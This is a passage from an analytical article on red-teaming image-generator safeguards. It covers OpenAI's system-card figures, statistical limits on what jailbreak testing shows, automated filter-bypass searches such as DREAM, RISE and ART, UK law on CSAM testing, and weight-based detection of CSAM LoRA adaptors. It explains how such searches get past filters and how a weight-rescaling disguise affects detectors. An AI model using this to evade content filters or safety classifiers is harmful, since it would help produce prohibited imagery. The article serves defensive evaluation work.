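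In this case, fixing one kind of vulnerability also fixed a very different kind, with almost no downside. But the result may not apply to image filters. Resisting prompt injection means following one rule, which is to ignore instructions that appear in the material being processed. An image filter may have no single rule to learn, because it has to recognise many kinds of prohibited content in many disguises.

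### What OpenAI's system cards measure

Providers rarely disclose how they fixed a particular jailbreak, but OpenAI's system cards let readers partly compare versions of its safeguards. OpenAI says it retrains its safety classifier in response to feedback. It also changes how its models behave. For example, it trained the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0's thinking mode to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. The table compares that product's two modes on prompts designed to cause violations.

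| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violating images that the safeguards caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images that were safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters look worse in thinking mode, but the final result is almost the same. A likely reason is that the model has already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving the filters with the harder ones. A provider that changed the model and then checked only its filters might wrongly conclude that the filters had become worse.

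OpenAI published the card for the 2.0 version in April 2026, before Mindgard's June findings became public. The card and the findings can both be accurate, because a system that handles 99% of one set of prompts safely may still fail most of the time on a kind of prompt that the set does not include.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI used language models for the first check on prompts and added a combined analysis of prompts and uploaded images to catch malicious edits. In OpenAI's tests, which used the same prompts for all models, a prohibited image would have reached the user in 1.09% of cases with the larger new model, 1.41% with the smaller one, and 1.64% with version 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

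Some categories had very few failures. For sexual content, the failure rate with the larger model fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case the number of failures fell from four to one. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two systems had different outcomes. If only three outcomes changed, all for the better, the result would be p = 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

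The larger model produced safe images significantly more often, in 77.0% of cases compared with 75.2%, while the share of blocked requests and images fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. The safer results on these prompts therefore seem to come more from the model's behaviour than from stricter blocking. But OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects. As the company acknowledges, the findings also apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which can't show how the new safeguards would handle a variation designed to get around them.

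Neither card includes the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how much a fix disrupts legitimate use, or whether OpenAI could make its filters stricter without blocking too many harmless requests.

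## What repeated red-teaming can and cannot establish

A provider needs to know how much testers missed, as well as which weaknesses they found. Statistical methods can give a partial estimate of what was missed, even when every attempt to bypass the filter failed.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose each test has the same chance p of success and the tests are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

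p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If 1,500 jailbreak attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, on the success rate with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, 1,500 straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. A rate of 0.2% would still mean up to 2,000 successes in a million similar attempts.

The limit can be far too low if the tests aren't independent. Suppose the 1,500 tests were 500 prompts sent three times each, all written from five strategies, as in the last stage of RISE. If the three images from a prompt tend to pass or fail together, there are effectively 500 tests, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If all the prompts from a strategy pass or fail together, there are effectively only five tests, and the exact formula gives a limit of 45%. The right figure is somewhere in between, and the tester usually can't tell where.

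Violations that the judge misses also raise the limit. If the judge catches a share r of real violations, a run of n tests with no flagged images gives a limit of about 3/(nr). For 1,500 tests, the limit is 0.29% at the 70% recall that Gemini achieved on DALL·E 3 nudity and 2.5% at NudeNet's 8% recall.

The biggest problem is that the limit applies only to prompts similar to those tested. In the audit of commercial services, none of the 2,048 prompts that DREAM had written against Stable Diffusion succeeded on GPT-Image-2, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the success rate. Yet 2.3% of the prompts RISE tried on that service during its search succeeded according to the same judge, about 16 times the limit. The calculation was correct for prompts like DREAM's, but RISE wrote different ones.

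People who want prohibited images search for prompts that get past the filter, then reuse and share them, rather than drawing requests at random from the tester's collection. If 10,000 people each try a prompt once and it succeeds half the time, the service will produce about 5,000 prohibited images, even if a random test would almost never include that prompt.

### Estimating what is still undiscovered

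Once a tester has some successes, their variety gives a clue to what is missing. Suppose a tester has 60 successes, sorts them into 12 kinds, and finds that three of the kinds have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all successes) = 3/60 = 5%.

To see why, we can imagine each of the 60 successes coming last. Only three would have been a new kind, because each of the other 57 shares its kind with at least one other success.

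Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought this method into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen. I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing, who had developed it earlier, while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

A discovery curve shows the same thing over time, by plotting the number of kinds found against the number of successes. An invented example:

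| Successes so far | Kinds found | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next success is a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 40 | 11 | 4 | 10% |
| 60 | 12 | 3 | 5% |

The curve flattens as new kinds become rarer, and the Good-Turing estimate is roughly its slope. If the 60 successes took 1,500 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

The estimate is rough with so few successes. One more kind seen only once would raise it from 5% to 6.7%. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, but with 60 successes that only guarantees a typical error of less than 13 percentage points. The 5% also doesn't show how many kinds remain. There could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones, and the rare ones could be the most serious.

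Software testers can use the estimate even before they find an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that it then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. The first error would itself be new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour of any kind. To do the same with an image service, a tester would have to sort the failed attempts into kinds too, perhaps by which filter blocked them, but many services reveal too little for that.

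### Where the comparison with species fails

Good-Turing assumes that every draw comes from the same fixed population. A search that learns from feedback breaks this assumption because the feedback changes the population it draws from. Suppose the tester above finds that one kind of prompt works well and uses it for another 60 successes. The estimate falls from 5% (3/60) to 2.5% (3/120), although the tester has explored nothing new. If another tester started with different seed prompts, most of their successes might still be of a new kind.

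A tester can partly avoid this by ending the adaptive search and sampling prompts by a fixed rule. The estimate then applies to prompts drawn by that rule, but still not to those an adversary would send. DREAM comes fairly close to this after training, although it adjusts its sampling as it goes to increase variety.

Kinds of jailbreak are also much harder to define than species. A zoologist can usually say whether two beetles belong to the same species, and a software tester can record which parts of a program an input ran, but a tester with only black-box access to an image service has no such record. Sorting the 60 successes by wording might give 30 kinds, 18 of them seen only once, for an estimate of 30%. Sorting them by general strategy might give four kinds, none seen only once, for an estimate of zero. A success can also belong to several kinds, for instance when a prompt exploits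 faults in two filters at once.

A provider would gain most from grouping successful jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Outsiders can't do this directly, but the provider could try, since it can see each filter's scores and test possible fixes.

### What a steady success rate means

In the audit, a search four times as long succeeded about as often per prompt. It is tempting to read a steady rate as a sign that the supply of weaknesses is endless, or else that past successes don't help. Neither follows. Two invented testers, A and B, both succeed with 5% of their prompts throughout:

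| Prompts sent | Successes | Kinds found by A | Kinds found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 12 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 12 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 12 | 40 |

Tester A seems to have found every kind of jailbreak this search can find, while Tester B is still finding new kinds as fast as before. Their success rates are identical because a jailbreak can be found more than once, and repeats still count as successes. Similarly, an ecologist who releases every animal will keep catching animals at the same rate long after finding the last new species.

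The growing total doesn't mean that successes are getting easier, either, because both testers still need 20 prompts for each one.

The success rate may also stay steady because two changes cancel out. A tester may be getting better at writing prompts while moving on to harder requests, or while the provider tightens the filter. To separate these effects, the tester would have to send a fixed set of prompts at intervals to check whether the service has changed, and try new methods on requests of equal difficulty.

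### What a feedback search overlooks

Li and colleagues, who built DREAM, describe most earlier automated attacks as the same loop. The program takes a seed prompt, scores the resulting image, changes the prompt based on the score, and repeats until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. Because the loop stops at the first success, it records at most one way past the filter for each seed.

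Such a search also tends to stay near its seeds, as RPG-RT did on DALL·E 3. If all the seeds are openly prohibited requests, the search may never reach weaknesses that involve harmless ones. *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such weaknesses directly, starting from a harmless prompt and a category of prohibited content. One model writes prompts, and another looks at each image and suggests changes. Detectors then check whether the prompt is harmless and the image unsafe. The reported success rates on three open models were 56% to 63%.

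Automated detectors labeled both the prompts and the images in that result, so some of the "harmless" prompts may have been suggestive and some of the "unsafe" images innocent. An accidental violation is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because nobody asked for the prohibited content. But it is still a weakness, and a search that only tries disguised versions of prohibited requests could run for years without finding it.

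Favouring what has already worked can also hide vulnerabilities. For example, a search might try each of two strategies 20 times and keep the better one. If strategy A succeeds 10% of the time and strategy B 2%, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that B will have no successes, in which case the search will probably drop it. That is sensible if the aim is to collect as many jailbreaks as possible, but if B exploits a separate fault, the provider never learns about it.

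When successes are very rare, the search gets no useful signal. If one prompt in 10,000 gets through in some area of the search space, 50 attempts there have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success. If all 50 fail and the target returns no scores, the tester can't distinguish that area from one with no weakness, even if someone who knew the right kind of prompt could succeed there half the time.

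Red-teaming can't test every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, and although most are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Li and colleagues therefore aim for a varied, representative sample of dangerous prompts. They cite earlier work in which training a model against a moderate number of such prompts also protected it against many similar ones. That is a good reason not to seek a complete list, but such training only helps with weaknesses that the sample represents.

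### Content that testers may not generate

All these methods require someone to produce and judge images, which is usually illegal for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibit even attempting to generate it, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. Without tests, n is zero, so the rule of three gives no upper limit.

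A provider may be able to run its prompt filter on written requests without the image model. This would show which requests the filter passes, but not what images the model would have generated. Tests with lawful content are only a rough substitute, since success rates differ so much between categories.

Britain is changing its law to allow some testing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that, under the existing rules, testers risked committing an offence if they created criminal images by accident. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities, such as the foundation, to run tests.

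The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its two sections on testing came into force on 29 June. These sections allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that would give authorised testers a defence, but don't create one themselves. The Secretary of State can also attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw authorisations. The defence could cover testing whether a tool can be used to create prohibited material, and examining whether someone has adapted a tool to do so. The listed offences cover extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults as well as CSAM.

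It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet. A tester has no protection under these sections until ministers have made regulations and authorised that tester. The UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026) confirms that creating or possessing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal. The Act also introduces an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce it, with a maximum sentence of five years, but in August the official text still listed that offence as not in force.

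### Auditing a model without generating images

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety charity Thorn released a paper on their method for examining adaptors without producing any images. Adaptors are small files that change an open model's weights so that it draws a particular subject or style. Most use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Offenders exchange adaptors made for CSAM, and a website that hosts thousands of new adaptors can't lawfully check them by looking at their output.

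The method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. The auditor attaches the adaptor to the open model it was made for.
2. The model processes random noise without a prompt, and the auditor never converts the result into an image.
3. The auditor records the activity of chosen internal layers and averages it over the processing steps and over many samples of noise.
4. A classifier, trained on adaptors of known types, sorts the adaptor by this average.

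In symbols, the average for an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ),

where νⱼ is one of m samples of noise and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the internal activity at step t of T. The idea is that training on a particular kind of content shifts the model's internal activity even when nobody asks for that content.

The researchers tested the method on CSAM adaptors held by authorised organisations, and compared them with about 1,000 others from a public website. The method identified every CSAM adaptor. The last column below applies the exact form of the rule of three to these results.

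| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026), calls this "100 percent accuracy", but it is 100% recall, since the method also wrongly flagged some harmless adaptors. On FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.2% of the ordinary adaptors and 1.9% of those for adult sexual content, though some of the flagged adult ones may have involved CSAM in their training. The researchers describe the results as evidence that the adaptor types can be separated, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

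Even a low false alarm rate matters on a large website. Suppose 100 of 100,000 new adaptors are for CSAM, and the method catches them all but also flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 2,100 adaptors, of which fewer than 5% would be for CSAM. That would still leave far fewer adaptors to check, but the website would need another lawful way to check them before accusing anyone.

Offenders may also try to disguise their adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues simulated one such attempt with adult content by rescaling the adaptors' weights. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random adult adaptor above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After rescaling, this fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for a classifier that read the weights directly, but went from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gaussian probing. They tested no other disguise, and they ask anyone who finds a way past the method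 to report it privately first.

The method has a narrower scope than red-teaming, since it detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on this content. It doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise from combining several adaptors, or that a base model has without an adaptor. It also requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial service, and it can't show whether a prompt would get past that service's filters.

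Training the classifier on real CSAM adaptors is another obstacle, because few organisations may lawfully hold them. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, used only harmless adaptors instead. Their method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't run the model at all. An adaptor adds a matrix ΔW to the weights of each layer it changes. In the simplest case,

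ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a determines when the change takes effect, w is what it adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then recovers the direction of w whatever the strength. The researchers used these directions to sort 300 adaptors by whether the faces in their training images looked like those of adults, youths or children. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, averaged over the three groups, the method scored 0.993.

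The score shows that an adaptor's weights reveal the apparent age of the people it generates. But an adaptor trained on ordinary pictures of children is usually harmless, so a screening tool would also have to recognise sexual content. Africa and colleagues deliberately didn't train on adaptors that combine the two.
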